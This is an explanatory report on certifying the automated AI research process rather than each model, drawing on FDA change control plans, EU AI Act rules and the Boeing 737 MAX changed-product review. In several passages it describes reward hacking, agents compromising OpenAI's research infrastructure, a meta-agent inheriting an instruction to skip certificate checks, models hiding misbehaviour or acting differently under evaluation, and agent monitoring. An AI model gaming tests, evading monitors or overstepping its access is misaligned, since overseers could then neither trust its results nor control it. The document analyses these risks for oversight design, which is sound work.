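# Certifying the automated AI research process instead of each resulting model

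## What a process certificate would cover, and why inspecting each model may be too slow

A process certificate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a checked statement that the way a developer produces its models meets agreed rules. Inspectors more commonly test and report on one finished model. Under a process certificate, later models from the same process would inherit certification without a full audit of their own. Regulators do something similar when they license a factory as well as sampling its products. The idea has become relevant because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and because any international agreement on AI would need a way for one state to check what a rival's laboratories produce. If new models arrive faster than inspectors can test them, checking the process may be the only way for inspectors to keep up.

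### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that developers set by training. In the first phase, pretraining, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight and η is the step size. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing faulty software, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person or another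 model. The training recipe is the code, data, objectives and settings that determine how these phases run.

Training does not write a model's aim into its weights in readable form. Suppose one trained model tends to fix the bug the user reported, and another tends to make the tests pass by any means. The two models get the same score on every task where these tendencies lead to the same behavior, so neither training nor a later evaluation made up of similar tasks can distinguish them. The difference appears only on tasks where a shortcut exists. A model that takes the shortcut is reward hacking, which means it scores well by means its designers did not intend.

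An inspector with a full copy of a model's weights has a long list of unlabelled numbers, and researchers can relate only parts of such a list to recognisable concepts. Beyond that, the inspector has to invent situations and watch what the model does in them, which takes time and covers only the situations that somebody thought of. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that AI systems may hide misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether safety was improving.

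### AI systems that do AI research

Automated AI research is AI development done by AI systems. A research agent is an AI system that does this work over many steps, with access to code, data and computers. A model built wholly or partly by an earlier model is that model's successor, and each round of building is a generation.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The engineers write the code, monitor running experiments, fix faults and assemble datasets, and agents took over this engineering work first.

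The fullest account from inside a laboratory is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain because it counts lines and ignores quality. Anthropic also gave its models the same task over time, which was to make a small model's training code run faster. Its best model achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

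Agents are weaker at choosing what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

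In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index of how much of the company's research Claude carries out. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. It also reports that Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how each was carried out, and had a separate Claude assign the level of automation. The index therefore relies on models produced by the research process it measures.

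In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put agent activity at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts tasks that agents finish without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. Success varied by type of task, which is why the title calls the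 frontier "jagged". Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

None of this amounts to a model that builds its successor alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 above 60%. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. They doubted that new data would settle the question, because the two camps interpret the same data using different assumptions.

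### The timing problem

Suppose one inspection takes 90 days and a developer produces a new model every 30 days. In a year, the developer produces 12 models and a single team working without a break inspects 4, leaving 8 unexamined. These numbers are illustrative, but 90 days is plausible. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying the pace of its research.

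With more staff, three teams working in rotation could inspect all 12 models, but each verdict would still arrive 90 days after the model did. By then, two newer models would be in use and a third would be due. If the inspected model had helped to build them, a bad verdict would cast doubt on all four models, and the developer would have to decide whether to discard three months of work. The real delay may be longer, since companies often use new models for internal research before releasing them, as Toner and colleagues found, and an outside inspection may not start until release.

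The interval may not shrink that far, because training needs computing power and faster programmers do not create more of it. People also disagree about how much a speedup in research would shorten the gap between generations. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, rejects this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two estimates, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

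Inspection could speed up as well. Chan and colleagues expect automated research to yield better oversight tools, and they point out that agents keep more complete logs than human researchers would tolerate. These help only if they narrow what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Agents that produce more code and experiments increase the need for oversight, and inspectors who rely on AI tools must have grounds to trust those tools, just as they must for the models they inspect. A slower schedule would ease the pressure on inspection, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has asked companies to adopt one voluntarily. Process certification is meant for the case where the schedule does not slow enough.

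### Four things to certify

A process certificate has to cover everything that shapes a successor model, which means at least the training code, the data pipelines, the objectives and the constraints on research agents. The certificate needs rules for each of these that an inspector can check without judging whether the resulting model is good.

The most obvious thing for a certificate to cover is the training code, and at Anthropic a model now writes most of the company's code. One checkable rule might require the developer to publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the code before a training run starts, and then to run only code that matches it. The fingerprint commits the developer to the code without revealing it. A second rule might require someone other than the author to approve every change, and it would have to settle whether a second copy of the same model counts as someone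 else. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public service.

Data pipelines are the programs that collect, generate and filter a model's training data. Toner and colleagues report that language models now judge and filter training data at massive scale, and that one employee of a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models. An earlier model can therefore shape its successor through the data even if the training code stays the same. The matching provenance rule requires every batch of data to carry a record of its source and of the exact version of any model that wrote or filtered it, with no uncertified model in the record.

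Objectives are whatever defines a good result during training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that the success of every kind of self-improvement depends on its evaluator, their term for any mechanism that turns a candidate result into a quality signal. Systems that grade themselves learn to exploit their own graders. An inspector could check that the developer declared all graders and their relative weights before the run, and that no research agent changed a grader while a run was using it. Checking whether the graders reward the right thing is harder and can't be done by comparing logs.

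The constraints on research agents are the newest item. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track AI permission lists, which record what their AI systems may do, and AI subversion incidents. Based on the permission lists, a certificate could require that no research agent have write access to the acceptance tests that its changes must pass, to the monitoring logs, or to its own list of permissions. An inspector can read the access settings and then try to break them. Trying to break them matters more, because permissions set on paper may not hold in practice, as happened at OpenAI. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions.

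Anthropic also monitors agents while they act. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and that its system had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly one in 47,000. Certification could require such a count, which would show how many actions the monitor stopped but not how many it missed.

No published scheme appears to combine these four parts in a single certificate that successors inherit. Review of AI-written code comes from company practice, permission lists from the proposals of Chan and colleagues, and the emphasis on evaluators from the survey by Chen and colleagues, who identify governance-grade measurement of self-improvement as the area of their field with the least work. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a closer theoretical match in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They ask for separate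 evidence about a single update, about effects that successors inherit, and about changes to the mechanism of improvement. They also cite work by Wang and colleagues that ties each of five levels of self-modification to outside evidence, criteria for adoption and means of recovery. This resembles a recertification trigger, a change large enough to end inheritance and require a new audit.

### How far the recipe may change

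How much a certificate can cover depends on how far the recipe may move after the audit. Pu and colleagues supply a useful notation. A learning system A, given experience E and an inductive bias B, produces a model h:

h = A(B, E)

The inductive bias is the set of built-in preferences that determine which model training produces, out of the many that would fit the same data. For certification, B can stand for the design choices in the recipe.

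With a fixed recipe, A and B stay the same and only the data change. The code then needs certifying only once, provided that the rules on data continue to apply. This easy case is rare at the leading laboratories, where the purpose of research is to change the recipe.

With a bounded recipe, B may change within stated limits. The developer might be free to use up to twice the computing power, to vary certain settings between two values, and to draw data from a list of approved sources. It is easy to check whether a change falls inside the limits, and one that falls outside them triggers recertification. It is harder to certify the whole range in the first place. Ten settings with three permitted values each make 3^10, or 59,049, different recipes, and developers will have trained models with only a handful of them. An audit of the original code is evidence about one recipe, so certifying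 the others depends on an argument that nothing surprising happens between the recipes that have been tried.

With an open recipe, research agents write new recipes themselves. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, an update function U chooses the next B, and in full recursive self-improvement the system can revise U too. A certificate for the original code would soon describe software no longer in use. Only the rules for making changes can persist from one generation to the next, so the certificate has to cover those rules: who or what may propose a change, which acceptance test it must pass, who controls the test, and who can reverse the change. Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction at the same place. They hold that improvement can be assessed against a fixed, external evaluator, but not once the system may also alter the criteria of improvement, because no fixed standard then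 remains.

An experiment by Roesner and Kohno, recounted by Pu and colleagues, shows how a change can go unnoticed in such a loop. The system, Hyperagents, contains a meta-agent that rewrites both a working agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software should normally reject. In response, the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Successor agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A single audit of the starting code would not have found the instruction, because the meta-agent added it later.

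The leading laboratories seem to be somewhere between a bounded recipe and an open one. People choose the direction. But according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff told the company's interviewers that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, and pretraining is the core of the recipe.

### What the certificate would assert

"Certified" could mean that the developer followed the process it declared, that the declared process obeys the agreed rules, or that every model the process produces is safe. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader in a rival government could easily confuse them.

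The developer followed its declared process if it ran the declared code on the declared data and machines, and ran nothing else. Attestation, which gives outsiders checkable evidence of what was computed, could in principle show whether this happened without anyone evaluating the model.

Checking whether the process obeys the rules requires reading what it contains. A developer could have perfect records showing that it followed its process exactly, but the process would still break the rules if it let agents edit their own graders.

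Neither guarantees that the model is safe. A developer could declare its graders, keep agents away from them, log every batch of data and run exactly the code it committed to. If the graders reward passing software tests, training that follows all these rules may still produce a reward hacker, a model that detects tests and satisfies them without doing the work. The recipe fixes what training rewards, but more than one disposition can earn that reward, which is also what makes weights hard to read.

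A certificate that covered only conduct and rules would still be useful. It would rule out secret changes to the recipe, and after an accident investigators could use it to identify which generation introduced a fault. To support a claim about safety, it would also need evidence that models from this process tend to have the relevant property, and that evidence has to come from inspecting some of them.

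### Twenty generations

Such evidence is probabilistic, and the chance that a desired property survives falls as the process repeats. If each generation independently has a 0.98 probability of keeping a property such as honest reporting to its overseers, and a lost property stays lost, the probability that it survives 20 generations is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. At one model a month, 20 generations take less than two years. Raising the 0.67 to 0.95 would require each generation to keep the property with probability 0.9974, which means cutting the failure rate to about an eighth.

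Inspectors also could not learn the 0.98 from experience in time. To show with 95% confidence that a process fails less than 2% of the time, they would need to inspect 149 models in a row without finding a failure, even if their inspections never erred. The single team, at four models a year, would take 37 years. After one year without a failure, it could rule out only failure rates above about 53% at the same confidence level.

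The weakest assumption in the calculation is that generations fail independently. Generations that share code, data filters and graders also share faults. At the extreme, the process is either sound or broken for every generation. If the chance that it is sound is 0.98, the chance of survival after 20 generations is still 0.98, so a long line of inheritance adds no risk. But if the process is broken, all the models fail together, and the older ones are no help in checking the newer ones.

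Erosion, by contrast, raises the risk of loss with each generation. A generation may keep the property by a narrower margin than its predecessor and then filter the data for the next. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point each generation, the probability that the property survives 20 generations drops to about 0.24. Anthropic's essay treats a version of this as a real possibility, in which the rare misalignment of present models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. The essay also allows that models could be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, in which case a lost property might come back.

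Periodic inspection reduces the number of generations the property must survive unobserved. If an audit of every fifth model reliably caught the loss, and the developer then went back to the last good version, that number would be only five. The probability of surviving five generations is 0.90 under the original assumptions. Periodic inspection still requires inspectors to be able to detect the loss.

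## Medical devices and EU rules: approving later versions in advance

Medical regulators face a milder version of the timing problem, because a company that sells diagnostic software may want to retrain it every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and a company normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company skip the second application. The company describes the planned changes and the tests each changed version must pass in its original application, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together. The European Union has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems and a different one for the most capable general-purpose models.

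### The law behind the plans

The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress put it into law on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 515C, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may set performance requirements for such changes and require the company to give notice if the device stops working as intended. FDA staff explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, that the section covers every type of device, with or without AI, and that plans are optional.

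The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives advice on writing a plan for an AI device. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025 and, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The reissued text, which Brown and Szewczyk summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), covers what a plan must include, how the FDA will review it and which changes still need a new application. Although the guidance is not binding, a company that departs from its authorised plan will generally have a device that is "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

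### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts. In the first, the description of modifications, the company lists the specific changes it intends to make and states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only changes that the company can test.

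In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will make and check each change on the list, including how it will collect and separate data, retrain the model, evaluate the result, and deliver the update to users. The company must name its performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, so the protocol contains a set of acceptance tests. The test data must stay separate from the data used to train the model or choose between candidate models, and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

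In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be. Five optional changes can produce 31 different modified devices, so a short list of changes makes the assessment much easier to write and to believe.

A company cannot use a plan to amend the plan itself. The FDA expects that any change to the plan's list, protocol or assessment will need a new application. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover also needs a new application, and the company must then have the plan authorised again for the modified device. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, the company may vary the experience E and, within limits, the inductive bias B, but it may not change the rule for choosing the next B.

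### Retraining an intensive-care alarm

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor. An AI model looks for patterns that occur when a patient starts to become unstable, and the software sounds an alarm when the model finds them. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

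The company first collects new data as the protocol prescribes, sets some aside for testing, and retrains the model on the rest. The new version must then show a statistically significant drop in the false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it catches) must be no more than a stated margin below that of the original device.

The FDA leaves the numbers in its example as letters, so suppose that the original device catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The floor is then 88%. The retrained model catches 895 of the 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89.5%, which looks comfortably high enough. But the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is

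0.895 − 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) ≈ 0.876

or 87.6%, so the company has not shown that the true figure is above the floor. If the model had caught 1,790 of 2,000 episodes, the same 89.5%, the interval would have ended at about 88.2% and the version would have passed on sensitivity.

Testing each update against the original device limits how far performance can fall over many updates. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the one before, ten updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 70% without a single failed test. Successive generations of AI models could decline in the same way. The FDA asks companies to test against the previous version as well, which would expose a sudden drop after a run of improvements. Congress added a similar safeguard for rival products in section 515C. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent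 to an older device, and the section requires comparison with the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. A maker can use an updated version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

If the retrained alarm passes, the company updates the labelling, tells users, files the evidence in its own quality records and releases the new version without sending the FDA a new application. If the alarm fails, the company must record the failure and may not release that change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

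The company can also pass every test and still end up outside the plan. In a second version of the example, a permitted kind of retraining leaves the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The company wants to advertise this ability, but it needs a new application to do so because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

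A company also loses the plan's protection if it departs from the declared method, whatever the result. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a permitted purpose, but has to judge the model against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it must apply again.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The developers ensured that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and compared the new version's results for patient subgroups with the previous version's.

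### Few devices have plans

Most companies have not used the option. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. If both teams had worked from the same list, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had plans, so they probably differed in which devices and documents they counted.

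Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify what holds companies back. One possible reason is that a plan takes substantial work up front and might not make updates any faster, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in December 2024.

The evidence on quality is mostly about paperwork. Of the 43 plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Only 72% reported all four. Some of the missing parts may exist in confidential files, since companies can keep trade secrets out of the public summaries. These figures don't measure whether devices updated under a plan work better or worse than others.

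The tests that a plan applies to each later version have a further weakness, because they use sensitivity as a proxy for what happens to patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviews every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and its title gives the main result. Later monitoring may not make up for this weakness. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

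### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The same paragraph says that changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the company specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

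The EU AI Act follows the same principle as the FDA, but in much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a company must define the range of permitted changes, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow. A European company could therefore satisfy the Act's wording with a looser description than the FDA would accept, unless regulators or standards bodies specify the precision required. Medical devices raise an extra difficulty because the EU's separate device law has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification".

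The exemption has little practical effect until the duties on high-risk systems apply. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, the EU's legislators agreed to move these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. So there is no record yet of how assessors will interpret Article 43(4).

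### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different part of the AI Act. Their developers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs said they expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

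A company that signs the Code agrees to carry out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds protections if they are not. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still fit the model. Outside evaluators normally test the model too.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allows the company to skip the independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The company also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for such a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It must still do its own assessment.

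To claim this relief, the company first needs a safe reference model. That model must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The company must know enough about the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools, access and safety protections. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk. Samwald and colleagues require that the company foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Finally, the company must know of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, access or protections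 that could be expected to increase the risk.

Architecture and protections concern how a model was made, but someone has to run the finished model to find its benchmark scores, abilities and tendencies. Two models would therefore not qualify just because they came from the same training code.

The benchmark condition also limits the relief to models that are no more capable in the relevant respect. A high score on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons is a sign of danger, so a smaller or cheaper version of an assessed model may qualify easily, but a successor built to be more capable often will not. A jump on a benchmark for a relevant risk as large as the one Anthropic measured on its training-code task would rule out the comparison.

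If a company made each approved model the reference for the next, the minor gains allowed each time could add up over several generations. The FDA is stricter on this point because it compares later versions with the original device.

Another rule in the chapter applies directly to the development process. Companies must reassess their safety framework every 12 months, and sooner if they are about to change how they develop models in a way that could foreseeably make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. This comes close to a recertification trigger, but the company decides whether a change is large enough, and the review covers the framework and how well the company has followed it.

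### What open-ended AI research would lack

Under the FDA's plans and the Code, somebody still tests each new version. Under an FDA plan, the company does the testing, using a method the regulator has already approved. This saves the regulator time and would remove the queue of models waiting for inspection, but it is not a precedent for accepting a successor that nobody has tested. The arrangement also depends on the company's honesty and the regulator's power to punish a breach, and one state has no such power over a laboratory in another.

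Open-ended research would also lack the list of changes. The FDA will consider plans in which software updates a device automatically, but it suggests that companies set boundaries on the updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement. Research agents that write new training recipes could do all three. A certificate could confine them to a bounded recipe, but the developer would then have to abandon any discoveries outside it or submit them for review. Aviation regulators also have to decide which changes to an approved aircraft need fresh review, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of misjudging this.

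A few numbers can summarize a device's safety if its intended use is narrow. The intensive-care alarm can miss an episode or sound without one, and the company can count both errors. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and runs experiments, and a test of one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. The alarm's unexpected predictive ability required a new application because the company wanted to claim it as a use. But users can find an unexpected ability in a general-purpose model, and the model can use it, even if the developer never mentions it.

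Medical tests also depend on an answer that comes from outside the model, such as whether the patient did become unstable. In AI research, another model often does the grading. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises other machines. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the agency's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for language models that act as judges, and proposes that when such a judge selects an update, the company should document an independent clinical evaluation of it. Most AI research has no ready equivalent of a clinical evaluation.

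A fixed test also becomes less reliable when developers can easily try many models. In the alarm example, a model whose true sensitivity was exactly at the 88% floor would have about a 2.5% chance of passing on sensitivity. If research agents produced 20 such models and tested each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. The FDA's limits on retesting make sense for a company that retrains a few times a year, but agents that try hundreds of candidates would need a strict cap on attempts. Self-improving systems that must pass a fixed test face this problem in every round.

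The alarm also cannot detect whether it is being tested, so its test results apply on the ward if the test patients resemble those treated there. A language model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. Its results would then not reliably predict its later behaviour, even with a larger sample or a stricter margin.

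## The Boeing 737 MAX: an inherited certificate that missed a dangerous change

Aircraft makers rely on inherited approval more heavily than makers of medical software do. When a company updates an aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already approved, it must show that the changed parts, and anything the changes affect, meet the rules. The rest keeps its old approval. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a type of sensor that Boeing had carried over unchanged.

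### Approving a design and approving a factory

The FAA approves a design with a type certificate. A production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one aircraft, identified by serial number, matches the design and is fit to fly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) makes this distinction. The Transportation Secretary appointed the committee, a panel of aviation experts, after the crashes.

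A process certificate for AI is better compared to an amended type certificate than to a production certificate. The FAA issues an amended type certificate when a company changes a design the agency has already approved. A production certificate also concerns how something is made, but a certified aircraft factory makes duplicates, so an inspector can compare each one with the approved drawings. A research process that produces successor models makes a new design each time, with no drawings to compare it with.

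### The changed-product rule

14 CFR 21.101, known as the changed-product rule, governs such changes. A changed aircraft must normally meet the safety regulations in force on the day the company applies. The company may use an older version of a regulation if the change is not significant or does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest version would add little to safety or be impractical. The resulting list of regulations is the aircraft's certification basis. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the company needs a new type certificate.

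The FAA's guidance on that last threshold concentrates on large structural changes and does not count changes to software or to the pilots' role, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. A similar threshold for an AI certificate might catch a tenfold increase in computing power but miss a one-line edit to a grader.

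The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains why Boeing updated the 737 again. Boeing had been planning a new aircraft until 2011, when American Airlines was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, whose A320 was getting more efficient engines. An industry analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

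Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737. In July 2012 the FAA ruled that together they made the MAX a significant change to the whole product, so the latest regulations applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. Boeing obtained exceptions to about 40 of them.

One of these concerned the alerts that tell pilots what has gone wrong. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central system that helps pilots decide which of several alerts to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that complying with the current alerting rule would add considerable cost, delay and pilot training. They planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and the FAA accepted the argument.

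### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could lead to a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS used readings of the wing's angle to the air from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

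Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now had to work in ordinary flight, where the g-force is normal, so requiring a high g-force could no longer prevent a false angle reading from activating it.

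The higher limit also made safety depend on how fast the pilots reacted. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. At the same speed, the old limit would have stopped the movement after 2.2 seconds whatever the pilot did. Under the new limit it could continue for 9.3 seconds, and MCAS could activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

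The 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, in which the pilot knows that a fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. In a simulator session in November 2012, before the limit rose, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this repeatedly in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

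### Two crashes in five months

In October 2018, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

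The next day, October 29, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for an uncontrolled stabiliser to the flight manual. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

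Indonesia's investigators noted in their final report that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, an older function that moves the same surface more slowly. Ethiopia's investigators also blamed MCAS in their final report, published in December 2022. The US and French accident investigators objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to how the crew had handled the emergency.

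### The sensor outside the review

Under the changed-product rule, reviewers look at each change and the areas it affects. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensor and MCAS did not affect it, so the sensor fell outside the review, even though a faulty sensor could set off MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine areas "affecting a change".

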